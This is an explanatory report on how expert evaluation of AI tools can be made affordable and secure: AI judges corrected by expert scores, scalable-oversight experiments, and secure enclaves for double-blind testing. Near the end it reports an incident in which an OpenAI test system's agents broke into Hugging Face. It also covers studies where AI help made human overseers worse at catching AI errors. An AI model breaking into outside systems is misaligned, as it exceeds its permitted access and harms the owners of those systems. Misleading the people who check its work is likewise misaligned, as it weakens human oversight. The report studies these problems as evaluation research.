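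Vincent illustrates the cost with AI systems that write long research reports. Suppose evaluators wanted a human-written report for one in ten of English Wikipedia's roughly 7 million articles. At five hours per report and $200 an hour, 700,000 reports would cost $700 million. Having two people do each one would double that to $1.4 billion, and Vincent thinks measuring disagreement properly could raise the cost to tens of billions.

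This greatly overstates what most evaluators need, because they can take a sample. With 1,000 randomly chosen reports, an evaluator could estimate a pass rate to within about three percentage points. Two experts per report would bring the cost to $2 million. But separate estimates for 100 professional fields would cost $200 million, and the evaluator would have to repeat much of the work as the questions leaked or the law changed. This cost is a serious obstacle for independent evaluators, even if a large AI company could pay it.

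Vincent also points out that experts now use AI in their own work, so a report sold as human-written may not be. Evaluators might have to watch experts by webcam or record their screens to check. That would raise the cost and make the work less attractive, which could strengthen the experts' bargaining position if they acted together.

So far, there is more evidence of experts competing for this work than refusing it. Mercor can advertise the same job to lawyers across the United States, so one who turns down $90 an hour may lose the contract to another. Wolfe and Dangol think the future the data firms describe looks precarious and more like lower-paid gig work than a traditional profession.

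A boycott could also hurt independent evaluators more than AI companies. If physicians refused all evaluation work, companies could offer them more money or use data they already held, while a university team would have to cancel its test. Professional bodies would help independent evaluation more by bargaining over the terms of the work, for example by insisting that experts may also judge the same product for an outside tester.

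## How far AI judges can stretch a few expert answers

A university group that cannot afford expert reference answers for 500 cases may still be able to afford them for 50. This reduces the cost from $112,500 to $11,250 but makes the result much less precise.

Count each answer as 1 if the experts accept it and 0 if they don't. If a tool's true accuracy is *p*, the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, and about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy:

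margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 90% accuracy, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so the margin with 500 cases is 1.96 × √(0.09/500), or about 2.6 percentage points. With 50 cases, it is about 8.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A discharge-summary tool that scores 90% on 50 cases could have a true accuracy of 82% or 98%, and a hospital would probably reject a tool at 82% and buy one at 98%.

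The formula is only approximate for small samples. It also assumes that the evaluator drew the cases at random and that the experts' scores are right. If a tool's errors cluster in a few complicated patients and the test includes several decisions about each patient, the real margin is wider.

An AI judge can score thousands of extra answers cheaply. This reduces sampling error but does not correct bias in the judge's scores. If the judge overrates answers by five points on average, its mean score will still be about five points too high after 10,000 cases.

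### Correcting the judge with expert scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use a small number of trusted measurements to correct a large number of automatic ones. Applied to an AI judge, it works like this:

1. The judge scores 10,000 answers and accepts 84% of them.
2. Experts and the judge both score another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same pool. The experts accept 81% and the judge accepts 85%.
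3. The evaluator adds the mean difference between expert and judge, −4 points, to the judge's 84%. The estimate is 80%.

The correction is right on average even if the judge is bad, because the judge's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What a bad judge costs is precision. If the judge alone scores *N* answers and both score *n*, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(judge)/*N* + Var(expert − judge)/*n*

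When *N* is very large, the first term is close to zero. The second term depends on how often the expert and the judge disagree about the same answer.

If a tool is 80% accurate and experts score it on 200 cases, the variance per case using the expert scores alone is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An AI judge might be wrong on 8% of cases, too lenient on half of those and too harsh on the other half. The difference between expert and judge is then 0 on 92% of cases, +1 on 4% and −1 on 4%, so its variance is 0.08. Adding the judge therefore halves the variance, which makes the 200 expert scores as precise as 400 would be alone and cuts the margin of error from 5.5 percentage points to 3.9.

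If the judge is wrong on 16% of cases, the variance is 0.16 again, so using the judge no longer reduces it. If the judge is worse than that, the evaluator would do better to ignore it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a well-chosen weight, adding the judge doesn't increase the variance.

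| Share of cases the judge gets wrong | Value of 200 expert scores, original method | Value of 200 expert scores, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 400 | About 457 |
| 16% | 200 | About 267 |
| 24% | About 133 | About 213 |

Real judges can be worse than any of these. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of 39,716 pairs of chatbot answers. If a model won half its comparisons and the judge's errors were evenly split, 200 human labels combined with the judge's optimally weighted predictions would give about the same precision as 231 human labels alone. Preferences between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste, so a judge might do better on questions with definite answers.

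This method reduces the expert hours an evaluation needs, but it still requires many records. To get 10,000 extra scores from the judge, an evaluator needs 10,000 extra cases and the tool's answer to each. If a team has only 200 patients' notes and experts have scored them all, it gains nothing from a judge. The expert-scored cases also have to be a random sample of the larger pool. If a hospital let experts see only its tidiest records, the correction would be based on the judge's mistakes on those records and could be wrong for the rest.

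### The factor-of-two limit

Evaluators most want to know about new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a model is better than the judge, the judge can at best halve the number of expert scores needed, however many answers it marks.

The proof first shows that the best possible gain is 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the experts' scores and the judge's. It then shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. Under those conditions, the gain is at most two.

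Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases and the AI judge grading it is also wrong on 10%. At best, the judge catches every real failure and all its errors are false alarms. It then rejects 20% of the answers, but only half of those are real failures, so experts still have to separate the failures from the false alarms. With this judge's help, 200 expert scores are worth as much as 360 without it. If the judge's errors are split evenly between false alarms and missed failures, it misses half the real failures, and the 200 scores are worth only about 249.

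The theorem does not apply to the two judges in the earlier example, because they agreed with the experts on 92% and 84% of cases, while the tool was right on only 80%. That is why 200 scores could be worth 457, more than double.

The theorem also assumes that every score is a pass or a fail, that the evaluator picks cases for the experts uniformly at random, and that the estimate must be unbiased without using a model of which cases the judge finds hard. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, that limit rises from two to four.

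In practice, the gains were often below the theorem's limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail judges, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These were 2024 models, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

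A high agreement rate can also be misleading. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that rejects 10% of its answers at random would agree with the experts on 82% of cases. It would also estimate the model's overall accuracy correctly, but its scores would contain no information about which answers were wrong.

Judges can also rank models in the wrong order. If a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, it will mark a better model wrong wherever that model is right and the judge is wrong. When several models answer correctly everything the judge does and more, the best of them gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues showed this with GPT-4 as the judge, Claude Sonnet as one model, and a series of invented models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers.

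The size of a judge's bias therefore depends on the model it is judging. An evaluator who has measured the bias on one vendor's tool can't safely apply the same correction to a competitor's, so each system needs its own expert scores.

### Ways around the limit

The limit matters much less when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A proof checker is the extreme case. In medicine, a judge that couldn't write a good discharge summary might still be able to tell whether a draft mentions the patient's blood thinner, though judging whether the draft is safe is harder.

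Evaluators can also choose more carefully which cases to show the experts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a vendor that updates a model and wants to know whether the new version is worse. If both versions give the same answer to a case, that case cannot change the difference between their scores, so the evaluator doesn't need to pay an expert to score it. If the versions differ on a tenth of cases, the evaluator needs roughly a tenth as many expert scores. An AI judge can help pick the most suspicious disagreements for experts to score, and a bad judge wastes money but doesn't invalidate the result.

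This would suit a hospital whose vendor has just replaced the model behind a classification tool. It is less useful for discharge summaries, because two versions of a model will rarely write identical ones. It also compares the two versions only with each other, and both could be unsafe.

Another approach uses experts who can't answer the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines a few full answers with many "complementary" labels, which rule out one wrong answer without giving the right one. A heart specialist might be sure that a patient's problem isn't cardiac but not know what it is. These labels each contain less information than a full answer, but an evaluator may be able to get many more of them.

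### Judges with and without reference answers

All these calculations take the judge's error rate as given. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, which took about an hour per question, including checks. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each answer, counting it as wrong if any step was wrong. The researchers then dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

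Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, the judge picked the correct answer from a pair. It had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a human. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Its own attempt at the question | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
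|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The AI judges were fairly reliable on questions they could answer themselves. On other questions, they needed somebody else's answer as a reference, and using their own made their judgments worse. With a human reference, even the small Qwen model was better at judging answers to questions it had got wrong than GPT-4o was without one.

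The reference has to be correct, though. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.46 with none, but it fell to 0.21 when the researchers supplied a reference with a mistake in it. Such mistakes are a realistic danger, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with MT-Bench had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

Experts may not have to write every reference. GPT-4o's answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61 when used as references, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, although experts may miss what it leaves out, as with XpertBench's AI-drafted criteria. A judge that uses its own answers as references tends to be more lenient toward its own work.

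The models in this experiment are old. GPT-4o got 68.1% of the finance questions right, and current models would probably do better. But evaluators keep replacing easy questions with harder ones, and a judge needs the most help on questions it can't answer itself.

This makes it harder to save on experts, because the judge needs a reference for every case it scores. At $225 a case, settling 10,000 references would cost $2.25 million. An evaluator who already has the 500-case set can reuse its references for every system. For each new system, experts could score 100 answers and leave the other 400 to the judge, at a cost of $7,500 instead of $37,500. If the judge is wrong on 8% of cases and the system is right on 80%, the result would be about as precise as 180 expert scores, which is well above the 100 paid for but well short of the full 500.

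### Calibrating judges to experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, but reliability varied considerably with the task, the rubric and the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians on only some of them. Combining several judges into a jury helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. An average could hide, for example, that a judge is good at rating clarity but poor at spotting a dangerous dose.

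Developers can also train a judge on expert scores. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) introduces PrecepTron, a judge for open-ended clinical reasoning, and 9,217 physician scores across six tasks. On real emergency department cases from a Boston hospital, PrecepTron agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers also improved a judge with only 93 physician-scored responses from two cases, and published their code and instructions. This is encouraging for small evaluators, but they would still need physicians to score enough other cases to show that the judge works beyond those two.

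*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI judges calibrated to experts, though its subject is news. The company Forum AI interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and had other experts label examples. Its staff then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels, and tested it on about 150 new sources cited in AI answers.

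The calibrated judge agreed with experts about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built a judge from a short task description and examples without expert labels. Those judges had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30.

The two agents created their own five-point scales and got only one round of revision, so some of the gap may have arisen because they lacked Forum AI's definition of a bad source. The calibrated judge did much worse on whole answers, where its sourcing scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. The researchers acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards, and that medicine or finance would need new experts and new standards. Forum AI also has an interest in the result because it developed the method it was testing.

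Readers need to know when an AI judge has replaced experts. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI designed GDPval for expert grading, but people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version that uses an AI judge. The two scores have similar names but rest on very different evidence.

### Helping non-experts do the checking

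An evaluator could give a non-expert an AI assistant instead of replacing the expert with a model. If this worked well enough, a nurse or a law student could check answers that now need a specialist. But the assistant may be wrong, and the person using it may not notice.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes "sandwiching", a test that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but does worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to reach reliable answers without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the remaining gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

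The first experiment used existing answer keys in place of live experts. On MMLU questions, people averaged 57% alone and 75% after chatting with an AI assistant, whose own best score was 66%. If experts would score 90%, as an earlier estimate suggested, the assistant's help closed a little over half the gap between unaided participants and experts. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in a real case. Some participants accepted confident false claims. When the group's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

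A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 items, including factual questions, AI agents' plans and possible cases of AI deception. Groups of three workers, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

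The researchers tried two kinds of help. One gave workers three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the task into parts and fill in the ones it was confident about.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

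Gemini's help raised the workers' overall accuracy by two points, but they became much worse at catching its errors. The gain came from cases where the AI was already right, where an overseer adds least. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans by AI agents fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues treat the comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of workers may account for part of the drop. The workers were not physicians or lawyers, who might be harder to mislead in their own field.

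The kind of help an AI gives reviewers probably matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts in AI answers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For a discharge summary, an assistant could show the reviewer every note that mentions the blood thinner without giving a verdict on the draft.

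These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform the best experts, but researchers can test them only on tasks where someone can establish the right answer. A method that passes those tests might still fail on harder tasks without anyone being able to detect the failure.

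Even on today's tasks, only someone who knows which AI answers were wrong can see the drop in error-catching. To anyone else, the two-point rise with Gemini's help would look like a modest success, or the workers' growing agreement with the AI like a sign that both were right. Shi and colleagues therefore accepted only datasets whose labels came from experts or curated answer keys and were, in their judgment, at least 90% accurate. They reviewed more than forty candidates and kept eight. To repeat the study on discharge summaries, a team would need the patients' notes and physicians' judgments of the drafts.

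## Testing on closed data without releasing it

An evaluator may not need a copy of patients' notes to test an AI tool on them. The test requires someone to run the tool on the notes, qualified people to judge what it writes, and a way to get the scores to the evaluator. Supporters of trusted access argue that all of this can happen while the notes stay under the hospital's control. On this view, much of the conflict between privacy and oversight comes from treating access to data as the same thing as its release.

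Commercial products are harder to test on closed data because the vendor has secrets too. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that a model owner and an evaluator have a "mutual privacy problem" when each needs information that the other wants to hide.

An evaluator needs to know that the version it is testing is the one on sale, but the vendor may prefer to keep this vague. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor needs the test questions, but the evaluator wants to keep them out of future training data. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements do particularly little to protect evaluators. They say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully held-out ones.

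Four methods reveal progressively less of the data:

| Method | Who can see the data | Who can see the model | What the evaluator gets | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved download | The evaluator | The evaluator, if the model is downloadable | A full copy of the data and every output | The evaluator, and any outside server it uses |
| Trusted research environment | Approved users, inside the system | Usually the system's operator and users | Results that pass an output check | The users, the operator and the people checking outputs |
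| Federated evaluation | Each data holder | Each data holder, unless the model is encrypted | Scores | The data holders, who prepare the cases and run the test |
| Secure enclave | The data's owner | The model's owner | Whatever both sides agreed to release | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the authors of the software |

### Downloads and research environments

Letting approved users download the data is the easiest method for experts, who can read a whole record and return to it when they disagree. The MIMIC hospital records are shared this way. But the data holder knows little about what happens to the copies, as UK Biobank found.

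In most trusted research environments, approved users can view the records through a remote desktop but can take out only results such as tables and graphs, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about the English platform of that name. A physician could therefore read a patient's notes and an AI draft inside the system, score the draft, and take out only the totals.

OpenSAFELY itself is stricter. It runs in the data centres of the two companies that supply record systems to family doctors and covers over 99% of England's population. Researchers never browse the records. *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* describes how they write their code on dummy data, publish it, and submit it to run on the real records. NHS England, which controls the data, must approve any results that leave the platform. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organizations had used the platform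 for more than 200 projects (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

This design would suit a test of a model that predicts strokes from diagnoses and prescriptions, but not a test of a discharge-summary tool, because, as *Impact of vaccination on the association of COVID-19 with cardiovascular diseases* notes, the data include no free text. Experts also couldn't grade individual answers against the records, which nobody outside can read.

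Until 2026, the platform was open only to research on COVID-19. Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that NHS England would accept other applications from 23 February to 30 April and decide on them by 31 May, which implied a wait of one to just over three months. Research projects also need an ethics review before NHS England can approve them. Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* reports a median of 28 days for non-commercial studies in 2025, though a university's own committee may be faster or slower.

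Some applications seem to have taken longer than planned. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) record an advisory group's support for several of them, including a University of Dundee study of blood thinners in patients with kidney disease. If Dundee applied before the deadline, it had waited at least 103 days for that support. OpenSAFELY lists a fee of £25,000 a year before tax. According to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, the pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, so a project that started in mid-August 2026 would have less than eight months.

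The European Union is planning a much larger system, the European Health Data Space. The regulation establishing it took effect in March 2025 and will oblige hospitals and other data holders to make many kinds of health data available for approved purposes, which expressly include testing and evaluating algorithms. Website rules and data licences usually lack such an exception for testing.

An evaluator will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The body has three months to decide, the data holder then has three months to provide the data, and the body normally has two more to make them available in a secure environment, a wait of up to eight months. The regulation also allows three-month extensions for both the decision and the data holder, which would bring the total to 14 months, and a vendor could easily have replaced its model by then.

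Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for genomic and clinical trial data apply from March 2031. The European system is therefore evidence that lawmakers can write testing into the rules, but not yet that outside evaluators will get useful access.

### Sending the model to the data

In federated evaluation, the evaluator sends the model to each data holder, who tests it on their own computers and returns only the scores. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, does this for medical models. In the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, 32 institutions on six continents used MedPerf to test 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans. The organizers reported that the models did well on average but failed on some institutions' data.

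Testing at many hospitals matters because an average can hide poor performance at one of them. If a model is 90% accurate at 31 hospitals and 40% accurate at another, its average across the 32 is about 88%. A buyer at that last hospital needs its separate figure.

Brain scans suit this kind of testing because a computer can measure how closely a model's outline matches a radiologist's. For discharge summaries, every hospital would need its own graders. Suppose each of 32 hospitals tested 30 summaries, and three physicians each spent ten minutes on every summary. That would take 480 hours and cost $72,000 at $150 an hour. The graders would also need training on shared examples, or two hospitals' scores could differ simply because one had stricter physicians.

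Outsiders can't check the reference answers in a closed test set. If a model scores badly at one hospital, the cause could be the model, unusual patients or mislabelled scans. Someone with permission to view that hospital's scans has to find out which.

Scores can also reveal private information about a patient. Suppose a model is right about 24 of 30 patients, and about 24 of the remaining 29 after the evaluator removes one woman. The model must have been wrong about her, so anyone who knows it predicted that she did not have HIV now knows that she does. Data holders therefore check outputs before releasing them and may refuse to report results for small groups.

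*Five safes task execution service* describes software that sends analyses to several research environments. In a demonstration with up to 100,000 artificial patients, two basic analyses took 21 to 51 seconds from submission to result, but manual review of outputs remains the main cause of delay. A large language model would take much longer to run than these analyses, and its free-text answers would take longer to check than a table because they can repeat details from patients' notes.

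Federated evaluation protects the data better than the model, because a hospital that receives the model could copy it. A developer whose business depends on keeping its weights secret will therefore probably refuse to send them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedPerf has more recently tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a secure enclave.

### How a secure enclave works

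A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops.

Encryption alone doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from copying the data and sending them out. The enclave therefore computes a hash of each layer of its software and signs the list, a process called attestation. If the source code is public, anyone can build their own copy and check that it gives the same hash. A user sends data only if the hashes match.

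Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to explain how an enclave lets two parties compute something together. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the enclave's attestation and then sends it their bank balance.

Testing an AI is harder because the code can be secret too. A developer may not want to show how its model runs, and an evaluator may not want to show how the scoring works. Under the proposed solution, each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Those functions can perform operations like multiplying numbers but can't send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it.

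### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, ran one with prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, also a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides in each evaluation.

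The technical report sets out the workflow:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and its own code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed record of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to practise on.
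5. Each side uploads its real material, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it, after confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

For the AVERI test, the enclave ran on Google Cloud with a single NVIDIA H100, a chip used to run AI models. The prompts came from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate safety test, which no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them.

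*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run.

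The 2026 test protected real secrets, but it fell short of the design. Gemini depended on some of Google's own code, which the team found too difficult to replace with open-source components. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

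These gaps matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, the party from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them as long as its unexamined code and its verification service worked as promised.

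Even so, this protects the prompts better than a contract would. If a developer only promises not to keep logs, one wrong setting could put the prompts into future training data. Here, a leak would probably have required a serious flaw in a security system that Google sells to other customers, or deliberate interference with it. Running the enclave on a competitor's cloud would reduce AVERI's reliance on Google, but Google would then have to trust the competitor's system with Gemini's weights.

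### Whether experts can still grade the answers

AVERI's staff could grade Gemini's answers because they had permission to read the prompts and the answers. A medical test would usually involve a third party. The hospital holds the notes, the vendor holds the model, and the independent evaluator has the physicians to grade the answers. An enclave can hide the notes from the vendor, but it doesn't give the evaluator's physicians a legal right to read them.

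The hospital's own physicians could do the grading. They already work with the notes, and the vendor would never see which cases they chose. But the hospital may not want to publish a bad result for a tool it has already bought. Alternatively, the evaluator's physicians could get approval to work inside the hospital's system, as they would in a trusted research environment. The enclave would then protect the test from the vendor, and ordinary access rules would still apply to protect the patients.

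An AI judge inside the enclave would avoid showing the notes to anyone else, except that experts would still need access to grade a random sample and correct the judge's errors.

This method may suit legal work better, because the expert and the data owner are often the same. A law firm could put client memos into an enclave with a vendor's research tool, and its own lawyers could grade the answers. The vendor would learn nothing about the clients. The firm would still need to make sure this was compatible with its duty of confidentiality, and would have the same reasons as before to keep the results private.

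### What it costs and how far it scales

Trask and colleagues report that encryption slows computation by less than 5% on the H100, and they identify legal agreements and code review as the main burden. A university group may lack the lawyers and security engineers that a large developer has for this work. This work should decrease if the parties can reuse the same agreement and approved code, but each new model may need another review.

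Memory is a bigger problem for large models. The H100 in the AVERI test had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100s, and more for working memory. The enclave would also have to protect the connections between them.

There is some evidence that evaluators can test on closed data without releasing it when the test runs on a single machine. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight newer NVIDIA chips. Encryption made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use. When evaluators also used a tool that records the model's internal activity, encryption slowed it by 33.4%, largely because the tool makes the main processor and the AI chips exchange many more messages, which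 must each be encrypted. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote the paper for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service they used.

Models that need several machines are even harder to test. According to the write-up of the 2024 rehearsal, the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model's design, and the Gemini team describes tests across many machines as its next milestone. The largest proprietary models have therefore not had a public double-blind test, though developers guard their weights most closely.

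Evaluators also have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreeing on an enclave could take most of that week. Charnock and colleagues also note that all the parties had to be online at once in the 2024 system.

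Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want evaluators to examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs, because that activity might reveal a dangerous ability that the model doesn't show in the test. They compare testing a model only through its outputs to doing biology without a microscope. The experiment on GLM-5.1 suggests that an enclave could allow this kind of examination. A hospital choosing a drafting tool mainly wants to know how many drafts contain dangerous mistakes, so it probably needs such an examination less than a government worried about cyberattacks does.

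### Access and evidence

After several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results are useful. The same question applies to closed expert data, because an evaluator can have secure access to excellent records and still run a poor test.

Attestation can prove which software ran, but not that the questions were sensible, the reference answers correct or the graders fair. An enclave would also have hidden the errors in FrontierMath. Attestation alone can't show that the tested model is the one customers use, either. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An evaluator could then check that a product carries the same identifier as the tested model, provided someone can verify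 the developer's labels.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* proposes three questions for judging a test: what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a vendor claims that its discharge-summary tool is safe for elderly patients, and a double-blind test on 500 patients finds that 96% of its drafts contain no dangerous error. If only 20 of those patients were over 70, the tool could have failed on every one of them and still scored 96%. Even if the test were perfectly secure, it would provide almost no evidence about whether the tool is safe for elderly patients.

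Someone independent has to inspect the hidden test cases. For AILuminate, working groups at MLCommons, including people from AVERI, defined the hazards and wrote the rules for judging answers. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the groups. This limits leaks, but it also means few people can notice a bad prompt.

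Evaluators also need to be free to ask awkward questions. After OpenAI's test system broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what its agents had done. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that their agreement with the company excluded examining how the behaviour arose during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the incident, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has taken steps towards becoming such an evaluator, so it has an interest in companies accepting this argument.

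*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for credible evaluation by outsiders working within AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. A hospital or law firm that lets someone test AI on its records could accept the same terms.

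The Gemini pilot met some of these conditions. AVERI said it took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of AI models from Google DeepMind and other developers. The participants published their method and openly discussed its weaknesses. But according to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no score for Gemini was made public.

Showing the result only to the developer may be reasonable for a first trial meant mainly to test whether the method works. It would be a poor model for routine oversight, because a hospital or regulator can't act on a result it hasn't seen. The European Health Data Space requires people who use its data to publish their results within 18 months of finishing. A similar term in enclave agreements could require the parties to publish the score, the number and type of cases, how often the graders agreed, and which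 version of the model they tested, without releasing the cases.

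## Consortia and professional bodies that pool expert data

A hospital that tests an AI tool on its own records pays the full cost, although every other hospital considering the tool could use the result. Hospitals could instead share the work through a consortium, a group of organizations that pool money, data or staff. Bar associations and medical societies could do something similar for their professions.

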